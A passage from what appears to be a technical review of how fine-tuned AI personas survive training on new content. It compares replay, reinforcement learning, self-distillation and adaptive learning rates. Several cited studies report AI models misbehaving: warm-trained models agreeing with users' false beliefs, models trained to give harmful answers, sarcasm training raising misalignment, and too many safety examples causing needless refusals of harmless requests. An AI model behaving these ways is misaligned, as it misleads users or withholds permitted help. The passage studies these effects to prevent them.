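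Gradient descent gives little support to the premise about decay. If the chemistry gradient for a weight is zero, the weight stays where it is unless training uses weight decay. This optional setting multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink a weight by only 0.1%. Some unrewarded behaviour does fade in practice, but Khursheed and colleagues' models mostly kept their taste in cheese while their preference for America often eroded, so a lack of reward can't be the full explanation.

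Oh and colleagues' persona-mixed RLVR is a counterexample, because it raised both maths accuracy and persona consistency. Their persona scores are noisy, but the result is a reason not to assume that a persona and new content must compete.

### Four causes of loss

When a persona does weaken, there are at least four possible causes, and more than one can operate in the same run.

**Overwriting**, the mechanism behind catastrophic forgetting, affects traits whether or not they relate to the new content, so the owner can test for it with an unrelated trait. Suppose the owner trains the tutor to prefer certain cheeses before training it on chemistry. The chemistry answers have no bearing on that preference, so if it fades along with the tutor's patience, overwriting is the likely cause.

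**Too small a share of persona examples** can be the cause when the owner mixes tutoring dialogues into the course. If the model can't tell from a prompt which kind of answer should follow, SFT teaches it to match the proportions in the data. Let s be the share of answers in character and p the model's probability of answering in character. The average error is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p = s. With 500 tutor dialogues among 10,000 similar examples, the model would learn to be the tutor 5% of the time. The sign of this cause is that fidelity follows the ratio. Doubling the dialogues alone improves it, while doubling the dialogues and the course together leaves it about the same.

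Oh and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning acts as a style filter, favouring whichever styles most often lead to correct answers. The owner can check for this effect before training by sampling many attempts at each problem and comparing the pass rates of answers in the tutor's voice and plain answers. If answers in the tutor's voice contain more mistakes, training will favour the plain style.

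**Reward that opposes the persona** penalises the character for doing what its specification requires. Khursheed and colleagues created this conflict on purpose by rewarding harmful answers, but a chemistry course could create it by accident. When a student asks for a homework answer, the tutor should reply with something like "What have you tried so far?" A checker that looks for the correct number gives that reply zero. To check for this conflict, the owner can write replies that follow the specification perfectly and run them through the grader. Low marks for these replies suggest that the reward opposes the persona, because under style selection replies lose marks only for mistakes.

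### Adding characters one after another

Teaching a model several characters in sequence is the clearest case of overwriting. Any damage to an earlier character probably comes from changes to shared weights, because training on one historical figure's dialogue doesn't reward the model for playing another badly.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) designed *Neeko* to address this problem. In ordinary LoRA, a layer with original weights W₀ turns an input x into W₀x + BAx, ignoring a scaling constant, and training changes only the small matrices B and A. If all characters share one pair of matrices, training on a new character changes the matrices that the earlier characters use.

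Neeko gives each character its own block, made up of columns of B and the matching rows of A. If each block has four columns and four rows, the third character has columns 9 to 12 of B and rows 9 to 12 of A. A small network called a gate compares the user's request with stored character profiles and activates one block. Neeko can add a character by "expansion", which freezes the existing blocks and trains a new one, or by "fusion", which blends the existing blocks according to the new character's profile and uses no new dialogue.

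When the gate picks the right block, the model does exactly the same calculation for an old character as it did before the new one was added, so only a mistake by the gate can harm retention. Yu and colleagues report that the gate chose correctly every time for the trained characters.

They built the system on LLaMA-2 7B, and GPT-3.5 scored its role-play from 1 to 7 on seven measures. These are the averages:

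| Method | Characters trained from the start | One character added later |
|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA | 5.54 | 5.48 |
| Neeko, expansion | 5.61 | 5.62 |
| Neeko, fusion | 5.61 | 5.57 |

(The first column has the same score for both versions of Neeko because they differ only in how they add a character.)

These scores don't measure forgetting, which people often describe as the problem Neeko solved. The right-hand column covers only the ninth character, which the models learned after eight others, and Yu and colleagues did not score the first eight again. They suggest that forgetting earlier characters could explain the shared LoRA's 5.48, but it's hard to see why that would make the newest character worse. The gap of 0.14 is small on a seven-point scale, and they give no margin of error.

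Three human raters also preferred expansion to the shared LoRA, scoring it 4.72 to 4.77 on the three knowledge measures against 4.46 to 4.49, but they too rated only the added character. GPT-3.5 gave the shared LoRA the higher score for staying in character over a long dialogue, 3.44 against 3.18. Neeko's clearer advantage is in memory use. It needed 14 GB, while a separate fully fine-tuned model for each character needed 108 GB and scored almost the same, 5.62, on the characters trained from the start.

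Later projects have continued to use separate adapters. Maiya and colleagues released each of their 11 characters as its own LoRA. *Persona Cartography*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training adapters meant to turn each of the Big Five personality traits up or down independently when the model is in use.

Separate blocks are less useful to the tutor's owner. Neeko's characters take turns, so the model can use one block and ignore the rest. The tutor has to explain chemistry in character, so the persona and the course must both be active in the same answer. The owner could train them as two separate adapters and add both to the original weights. Training one adapter would not overwrite the other, but each would still alter the activations that the other works on.

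### What a persona prompt costs the task

A persona can also make the model worse at its task. Prompted personas are useful for studying this effect because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so overwriting can't explain a drop in performance.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected requests from real chat logs in which users had given the model a role, such as data scientist. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same instructions to both. For one request, the instructions were to write exactly eight sentences and end with a fixed phrase. A program checked whether the answers followed the instructions.

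With the role included, strict instruction-following fell in all eight models. The drop ranged from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance fell more for instructions about the content of the text than for those about its outer structure. Adjusting for answer length hardly changed the result.

The role also added expert depth to most models' answers, according to a judge model, with gains of 18 to 20 points for the four Qwen models. In one example about detecting sepsis, adding "as a data scientist" led the model to choose methods suited to rare cases and include a warning that giving fluids could be dangerous after a brain injury. The role also made some answers slightly more likely to include unsupported statistics and names, but this effect disappeared after adjusting for length.

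Across the models, losses in instruction-following did not track gains in expertise. Llama lost the most instruction-following and gained only 1 point of depth, while GPT-5.4 lost 20 points of instruction-following and gained nearly 8 of depth. Perhaps the role and the detailed instructions make competing demands on the same text, and some models handle the conflict better than others. If the tutor's owner tests chemistry without the persona before the course and with it afterwards, the drop in instruction-following could look like a failure to learn.

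### Prompting, training and steering compared

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model each of the Big Five traits: prompting with examples, LoRA fine-tuning, and steering its activations. They tested two small models on MMLU and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The table shows the change in score from the unmodified model, averaged over the five traits, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

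| Model and method | Trait | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, prompting | +0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuning | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2 2B, steering | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, prompting | +0.65 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuning | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning instils traits most strongly but consistently causes a larger drop in task performance, because personality competes with other uses of the weights. Their figures show this larger drop only for Gemma on GAIA. On MMLU, prompting and fine-tuning lowered Gemma's performance equally on average, and fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's almost not at all on either test. Steering lowered performance the most, at least on Gemma.

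The effects also differ widely between traits, which the averages obscure. Fine-tuning Gemma to be more neurotic lowered its MMLU score by 0.15, while making it more conscientious raised the score by 0.01. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that making models less conscientious reduced their scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and several safety tests. Some of that drop is to be expected from a careless character. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* induced Big Five traits by acting on individual neurons and found that the effects also varied strongly by task across six cognitive benchmarks.

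### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

Warmth is a better test than carelessness because a warm character has no obvious reason to get facts wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on warm replies. They then asked factual and medical questions and tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often on every test. Averaged over models and tasks, the error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the average effect.)

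The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user was deferential. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For a tutor, the worrying case is a discouraged student who is confident about a wrong answer.

Training on the cold replies is a good control because it used the same conversations and, for the open models, the same settings. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above. If fine-tuning itself had overwritten factual knowledge, the cold models should have become less accurate too. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So most of the warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to contradict the user.

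This would also explain why standard benchmarks don't detect the problem. Maiya and colleagues found only small average changes in their benign characters' scores on multiple-choice tests, but those tests don't include users who are sad or insist on a wrong answer. A tutor could pass the chemistry exam and still tell an upset student that a mistaken equation is fine.

Warmth instructions in the prompt also reduced accuracy, though by a smaller and less consistent amount. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often soften the truth. If so, examples of warm but honest disagreement might weaken it. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy.

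### Side effects on other values

Training one character can also change traits that its constitution never mentions. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) measured this for Maiya and colleagues' 11 characters in Qwen 2.5 7B. It scored each trained model on all 11 constitutions, which gave 121 results.

The scores come from *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models judge one another. Two models respond to the same moral dilemma, and a third decides which response fits a constitution better. From many such verdicts, the method estimates how much each judge trusts each model. A model's final score t is the average trust it receives, with more weight given to judges that score well themselves. With N models in the comparison, the conversion to an Elo rating is

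Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N · t)

A gain of 156 points therefore means that t has become 10^(156/400), or about 2.5, times as large.

Maiya and colleagues scored each character on its own constitution, and scores rose on average, so the training mostly worked. Sycophancy rose by 241 points, humour by 226 and goodness (which they call "flourishing") by only 15. Goodness probably had little room to rise because Qwen's developers had already trained the model to be helpful, harmless and honest.

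Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. This is the grid's most useful result for retention because goodness is close to the default assistant persona, so each of the ten runs can serve as a before-and-after test of whether that persona survives training on another character.

Most surprisingly, the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The researchers did not see this link between sarcasm and misalignment when they prompted Qwen to be sarcastic, because the judges treated its exaggerated irony as a performance. Prompting also lowered the goodness score less than training did. The misalignment prompt even raised it, since Qwen often refused to follow the prompt.

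In a further experiment, models trained to have one character received a prompt for another. The loving model stayed loving under sarcastic and misaligned prompts, while a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour. This suggests that some characters are much easier to displace than others, although the experiment tested competing prompts, not further training.

All these scores warrant caution because they come from one small model and one set of moral dilemmas, and moral dilemmas are an odd way to test for a mathematical or poetic character. The method also assumes that models fitting a constitution are good judges of it, and the researchers acknowledge that a misaligned model may not judge anything well.

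*Context Awareness*, another LessWrong post, gives some independent support for the concern about sarcasm, but suggests that the effect depends on the model. It describes fine-tuning models with the same 11 characters on data that causes emergent misalignment. In Qwen 2.5 7B, every character reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. Most did so in Llama 3.1 8B too, but sarcasm made the misalignment far worse.

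### Plotting gain against loss

To see whether learning and persona loss really go together, the owner can plot them against each other. Each saved checkpoint gives one point:

- The horizontal position is the task gain, which is the score on new chemistry questions minus the score before the course.
- The vertical position is the persona loss, which is 1 minus retention. If retention is 0.8, the loss is 0.2.

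Joining the checkpoints from one training run gives a curve. A point is "dominated" if another point has at least as much gain and no more loss, and is better on at least one of the two. The points that are not dominated form the frontier.

In an invented example, a tutor model trained with plain SFT on an answer key gains 10 points on the new content and loses 0.2 in persona fidelity after one pass. After two passes, it has gained 15 points and lost 0.5. The owner then rewrites the same answers in the tutor's manner and trains again. This time the model loses only 0.05 for a 10-point gain and 0.1 for a 15-point gain, so most of the fidelity loss in the first run came from how the answers were written.

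Handa and colleagues' results can be plotted in a similar way, with trait gain on one axis and task loss on the other. On Gemma, prompting dominates steering on both tests. On LLaMA, fine-tuning slightly beats prompting on every measure, so there is no trade-off between the two. With Gemma on GAIA there is a trade-off, because fine-tuning's trait score is 0.05 higher than prompting's but its task score is 0.13 lower. Whether the choice of method involves a trade-off therefore depends on the model and the test.

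A frontier also needs margins of error. If the owner tries 30 settings and keeps the best, some of those will have scored well by luck. Scoring them again on new questions gives a fairer estimate of their performance.

Even a well-measured frontier describes only the methods on it. A downward bend or a steep slope shows how much persona fidelity the best current methods lose as the model learns new content, but a new method could do better. Showing that a trade-off is necessary means showing that no method can beat the frontier, which takes an argument about the task and the persona as well as experiments.

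Such an argument is sometimes easy to make. Suppose the chemistry test counts an answer as correct only if the first reply contains the full solution, and the tutor's specification says to withhold it on those same questions. If a is the share of questions on which the model gives the solution and f the share on which it withholds it, then

a + f ≤ 1

No training method can get past that line, because the two scores require opposite behaviour. The owner can remove the conflict by testing the chemistry differently, for instance by asking the tutor to find the mistake in a student's attempt. Changing the test can't remove the conflict for a kindergartener persona that has to solve competition maths unaided and still be a convincing five-year-old.

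## Methods for keeping a persona while teaching new content

If the course doesn't directly contradict the tutor's specification, the owner can change what the model trains on, who writes the training text, how far each training step moves the weights, and when the character training happens. Researchers have tested most of these methods on skills and facts, but only a few on a persona. A good result therefore often shows that a method protects skills or facts, but not that it would protect the tutor's persona.

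### Replay

Replay means mixing old material into the new training. For the tutor, that would be conversations in which it teaches in character. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the loss as

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_new is the prediction error on the new material and λ sets the weight of the replay. They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary prediction error on the old text. The other is the KL divergence between a frozen copy of the model and the model in training, which penalises any change in the predictions on that text.

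Suppose a batch contains eight chemistry answers, with an average error of 1.20, and two tutor conversations. A student has just asked for finished homework. The frozen copy begins its reply with "What" with probability 0.6, "The" with 0.3 and "Let" with 0.1. The model in training now gives these words 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The divergence at this token is

0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.1) = 0.243 − 0.153 + 0 = 0.09

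If 0.09 is also the average over both conversations, the total loss is 1.29 with λ = 1 and 2.10 with λ = 10. At the first step the two models are identical, so the divergence is zero and this kind of replay has no effect until training changes the model.

Many developers would put all ten texts in one batch and average the ordinary errors. If the texts are equally long, that gives 0.8 · L_new + 0.2 · L_replay, the same balance as λ = 0.25. Marek and colleagues used λ = 10 when they trained a small model on maths, which puts 40 times as much relative weight on replay. Mixing in 20% tutor conversations may therefore protect the tutor persona much less than their results suggest.

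The model can write the old text itself, so an archive isn't necessary. In one experiment, a tiny model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay but stayed intact when it trained on examples that a frozen copy of itself had generated before each new task.

The most realistic test involved fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The model generated its own replay text from only the token that marks the start of a document, producing passages that resembled web pages and research papers. Replay with the KL loss almost entirely prevented losses on three general benchmarks. Training on another model's pretraining data with the ordinary prediction loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn that unfamiliar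 text too.

Text of this kind would give little protection to a tutor persona, because the tutor doesn't appear in it. The owner would do better to collect student messages and have the model answer them before the course begins. For a prompted persona, the replay conversations should include the persona's instruction.

Replay can't prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two versions of a 6-million-parameter model. The version pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. The version pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost English as it gained Spanish, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two.

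For the tutor, this lower bound is probably small. The paper cites estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could hold at least 16 billion bits. A course of 5,000 answers, at 200 tokens each, has a million tokens. At a generous 10 bits per token, the course would fill less than 0.1% of that capacity. However, most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, and none measured persona fidelity.

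In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) used replay on a much larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Drayson trained it in Welsh, British customs and working in a computer terminal, and gave it a new identity through 2,000 questions and answers on topics such as its name and maker. The original model wrote the identity answers with a description of the new identity in its prompt, and Drayson left that description out of the training examples.

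Replay made up 22% of the examples. The model's score on the terminal benchmark rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, while its GSM8K score went from 93.6% to 94.0%. The main results don't include a version trained without replay or a score for the new identity, so they show only that general skills can survive such a mixture. The identity answers made up 1.7% of the examples but only 0.03% of the tokens. An owner who mixes short tutor replies with long chemistry solutions should count both examples and tokens.

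### Which behaviour to replay

A small number of well-chosen examples can make a difference. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions and added 50 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. A reward model then scored the replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals spread across types of harm |
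|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Selecting examples helped most when there were around 150 of them. With 1,000, random examples did nearly as well as selected ones. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than the three other kinds of example the researchers tried, which included helpful answers to harmless requests.

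According to the abstract, 0.05% extra data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%. The 0.05% appears to be an error for 0.5%. In the results, harmfulness falls by 41%, from 2.37 to 1.39, with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of the data. Adding 0.05% would mean ten examples, but the smallest addition in the results is 50.

This is evidence about safety behaviour, and the main results don't include the model's score before fine-tuning, so nobody can calculate retention from them. But the tutor's rule about homework also governs a decision that ordinary course material rarely tests. About a hundred conversations in which different students ask for finished work in different ways might protect that rule better than the same number of friendly explanations. Pham and colleagues also found that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests, and a tutor could likewise become reluctant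 to help with homework at all.

Replay is less effective when the new training rewards the opposite behaviour. When Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for following the constitution during such training, the models still learned to give harmful answers, but more slowly.

### Text the model writes itself

On-policy data is text that the model generates itself as training proceeds. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing* (a different group from the one that introduced persona vectors), compared SFT on answers from a larger model with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They trained four models on one task at a time and measured the average drop on other tasks, including maths and safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

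| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative drop means a small improvement. Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and usually produced at least as much learning, though SFT produced larger gains on instruction-following.

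Chen and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning is "mode-seeking". They picture the model's answers as a distribution with two modes, or peaks. The old mode covers what the model can already do, and the new mode is its first, misplaced attempt at the new task. The ideal model has the old mode unchanged and the new one in the right place.

SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which becomes very large when the target includes answers to which the model gives almost no probability. Training can reduce it quickly by spreading probability over those answers, and some of that probability comes from the answers the model used to favour.

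Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target), which depends only on answers the model produces. Answers from the old peak of the model's distribution already have high probability under the target, so little has to change. When the model produces an answer from the misplaced peak, the update moves that peak towards the target.

In a simulation of this two-hump model, the model had to gain 0.9 in overlap with the new task, on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT reduced its overlap with the old hump by 0.12, and reinforcement learning reduced it by almost nothing. This result depends on starting with two humps. When the model started with only one, reinforcement learning lost slightly more overlap than SFT (0.70 against 0.64), because the model had to move away from the old behaviour to reach the new. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far away.

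The picture of separate humps fits a tutor that has to remain a tutor on history while it learns chemistry. It fits less well when the tutor must explain chemistry in character, because the same answer then contains both the persona and the new content.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in ways other than who writes the training text. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and forgetting hardly changed except when they trained Llama models on instruction-following. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but forgot about as little. Training on the model's own text is therefore the most likely reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The text also has to be recent, since SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, while SFT on answers that the model rewrote at the start of each pass caused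 little or none.

Chen and colleagues also found a much weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence than Lambert reports. Their correlation was only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27, compared with Lambert's 0.96. A small divergence on chemistry questions is therefore weak evidence that the tutor has kept its persona.

Their closest measure to a persona is AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. Llama won 41.6% of comparisons before training. After training on arithmetic puzzles, it won 0.0% with SFT and 42.0% with reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval measures reply quality, not character, but a model whose win rate falls to zero has probably lost much of its usual manner too.

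Tests on actual personas have given conflicting results. In Oh and colleagues' maths experiment, RLVR preserved a prompted persona better than plain SFT, though the scores were noisy. Baines and colleagues found the reverse for a trained-in motive.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a course usually comes as worked answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such answers into on-policy training by using one model in two roles:

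1. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, sees the question and the worked answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The model learns from what it would say if it were shown the worked answer. On a tool-use task, the teacher, which is the same model with the worked answer, solved every example, compared with 42% for the model without it. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

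Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model answered 89% of questions entirely correctly after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98% and 80% respectively. When one model learned three skills in sequence, including answering university chemistry questions, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with SFT.

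Self-distillation can also preserve how a model answers. When the researchers trained a reasoning model on medical questions with only short answers, SFT cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. However, length is only one part of how a model answers, and none of these experiments measured persona.

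The training took about four times as long as SFT and 2.5 times as much computation. It also did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt. Student models sometimes copied phrases like "Based on the text…" from the teacher, even though their own prompts included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

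By default, the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's. If the tutor's character begins to fade, the teacher's could fade too, so freezing the teacher may be safer for keeping a persona. The owner could also put the tutor's specification in the teacher's prompt next to the worked answer, so that the student learns the chemistry and the manner together. Shenfeld and colleagues did not try this.

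*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar comparison for coding. Self-distillation scored 48.8% on the new task and averaged 42.4 on held-out tests. SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers scored 42.7% on the new task and averaged 41.4 on the held-out tests. The held-out averages differ by only 1 point, so the main advantage of self-distillation here was in learning the new task rather than in retention.

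### Limits on movement

A KL penalty added to SFT gives the loss

L = −average of log p(y | x) + λ · average of KL(p₀(· | z) ‖ p(· | z))

where x and y are course questions and answers, p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training and z is a prompt on which the two should agree. The choice of z matters as much as λ. If z is a chemistry question, the penalty resists the very changes that the course is meant to make. If z is a student asking for finished homework, the penalty protects the tutor, and the method is the same as replay with a KL term.

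*Objective Matters* provides the main evidence on personality. A KL penalty with p and p₀ swapped kept answers to Dark Triad questions stable but reduced the gains in maths.

A smaller learning rate also limits movement, but Marek and colleagues found that halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new material. Chen and colleagues found that models trained using SFT with a low rate forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes.

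Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose changing the rate during training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the damage from one step is at most roughly proportional to η√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the current training loss. To hold that product constant, they set

η = η_base / √L

with a cap on η and a smoothed value of L. If η_base is 0.00001, the rate is 0.000005 when the loss is 4 and 0.00002 when it has fallen to 0.25. So the model takes small steps while the material is unfamiliar and larger ones once it fits.

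They call the method FINCH. In one test, Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 invented authors:

| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| SFT with a small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Across six combinations of model and task, forgetting was 93% lower than with SFT. In this total, gains on one benchmark can offset losses on another. For Llama-3-8B on the same facts, the average change of −1.2 includes a loss of 4.2 points on one benchmark and a gain of 2.2 on another.

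Two results from the Qwen model concern the default assistant's character. SFT lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points, while FINCH lowered it by 2.6. Both methods also made its stated confidence a less reliable sign of whether it was right, but FINCH did so to a lesser degree. A tutor that learns new chemistry could benefit from FINCH's smaller declines in both, since students need to know when it is unsure.

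FINCH changes the pace of training but not the answers the model trains on, so it can't stop the model from learning their style. It is more promising for traits that the new training data doesn't address. Prashant and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### When to train the character

Li, Wichers et al., Kutasov et al., and Minder et al. train character before or during the stages that turn a model into an assistant. A character learned this early can influence how the model interprets later examples and what it tries during reinforcement learning. The advantage of early training lasted in Kutasov et al.'s study, where later training rewarded similar conduct, but mostly disappeared in OpenAI's midtraining study.

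Maiya and colleagues train character late, although they don't argue for that order. Their method starts from released chat models, so an owner could apply it after the chemistry course. No later training would then overwrite the character, but the character training could overwrite some chemistry. In Khursheed and colleagues' models, scores for science knowledge and instruction-following fell after training on documents about the constitution. The scores recovered almost fully by the end of reinforcement learning, which mixed constitution questions with maths, code and chat. This is a good reason to include some chemistry in a late round of character training.

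Late training can also repair damage from fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method from the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model goes through SFT, then answers general prompts with the original model as its teacher. This restored some, but not all, of the lost abilities. These were general skills, and a persona might respond differently.

Jagadeesh and colleagues interleaved persona training with training on new content, and Oh and colleagues did something similar with persona prompts. Interleaving helps because it continues to train the persona while the model's weights are changing. Like replay, it works less well when the rest of the training rewards breaking the persona's rules.

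None of these studies compares all three orders with the same model, character and task. Until someone does, interleaving is a reasonable default for a neutral course, with a short round of persona training at the end if tests show that persona fidelity has dropped.

### An order of work for the tutor's owner

1. Check whether the course needs training at all. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on new facts, a model that always had the right article in its prompt answered 91% of questions entirely correctly, against 89% after self-distillation. Looking facts up leaves the weights alone, though a real search would sometimes find the wrong article.
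2. Score the tutor twice before training, on both its manner and its decisions, to measure how much the scores vary by chance. *Do AI Personas Grow?* used the same kind of retest.
3. Remove examples that contradict the specification. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 2% of contrary examples were enough to make the dispatcher mostly abandon its Charter. If a grader will reward the answers, run ideal tutor replies through it first.
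4. Put the chemistry in the tutor's own words. SFT on persona-styled solutions preserved persona consistency in Oh and colleagues' experiment, although maths accuracy still fell. Self-distillation is worth trying if the model is large enough. Otherwise, the model can rewrite the answers before each pass, with a check that they are still correct.
5. Add replay from tutor conversations, including varied requests for finished homework. One replay text for every four new ones matches Marek and colleagues' usual batch sizes, but the weight λ needs its own test.
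6. Try a learning rate that adapts to the loss, and save checkpoints. Compare them at equal chemistry scores, as Wen and Zhang did with edited facts.
7. Repeat the original tests, and add long conversations and students who keep pressing for answers. If the tutor has lost something, give it a short round of character training with some chemistry mixed in, then test both again.

The methods differ most in how directly anyone has tested them on a persona:

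| Method | Mechanism | Evidence | Cost to new learning | Tested on a persona? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a KL term | Penalises changed predictions on old text | Almost no loss on three benchmarks in a 1B model | Small if the model has spare capacity | No |
| Selected behaviour examples | Adds examples of a decision worth keeping | Harm score of 1.19 with 150 chosen examples, 1.48 with random ones | Too many cause needless refusals | No, safety behaviour only |
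| Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | Adjusts answers the model already gives | Llama 8B dropped by at most 3.4 points elsewhere, against 27.8 to 38.5 with SFT | Smaller gains on instruction-following | Yes, with mixed results |
| Self-distillation | The model learns from itself with the worked answer in view | 89% on new facts, against 80% with SFT, and less forgetting | About four times the training time; weak on small models | No |
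| KL penalty in SFT | Penalises distance from the original model | Dark Triad answers stayed level | Smaller gains in maths | Default persona, by self-report |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | Takes smaller steps when the error is high | 93% less forgetting over six settings | Almost none: 83.3% against 83.5% | No |
| Interleaved character training | Rewards the character during task training | Better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, but only slowed the loss under an opposing reward | Slightly more refusals | Yes, trained-in traits |
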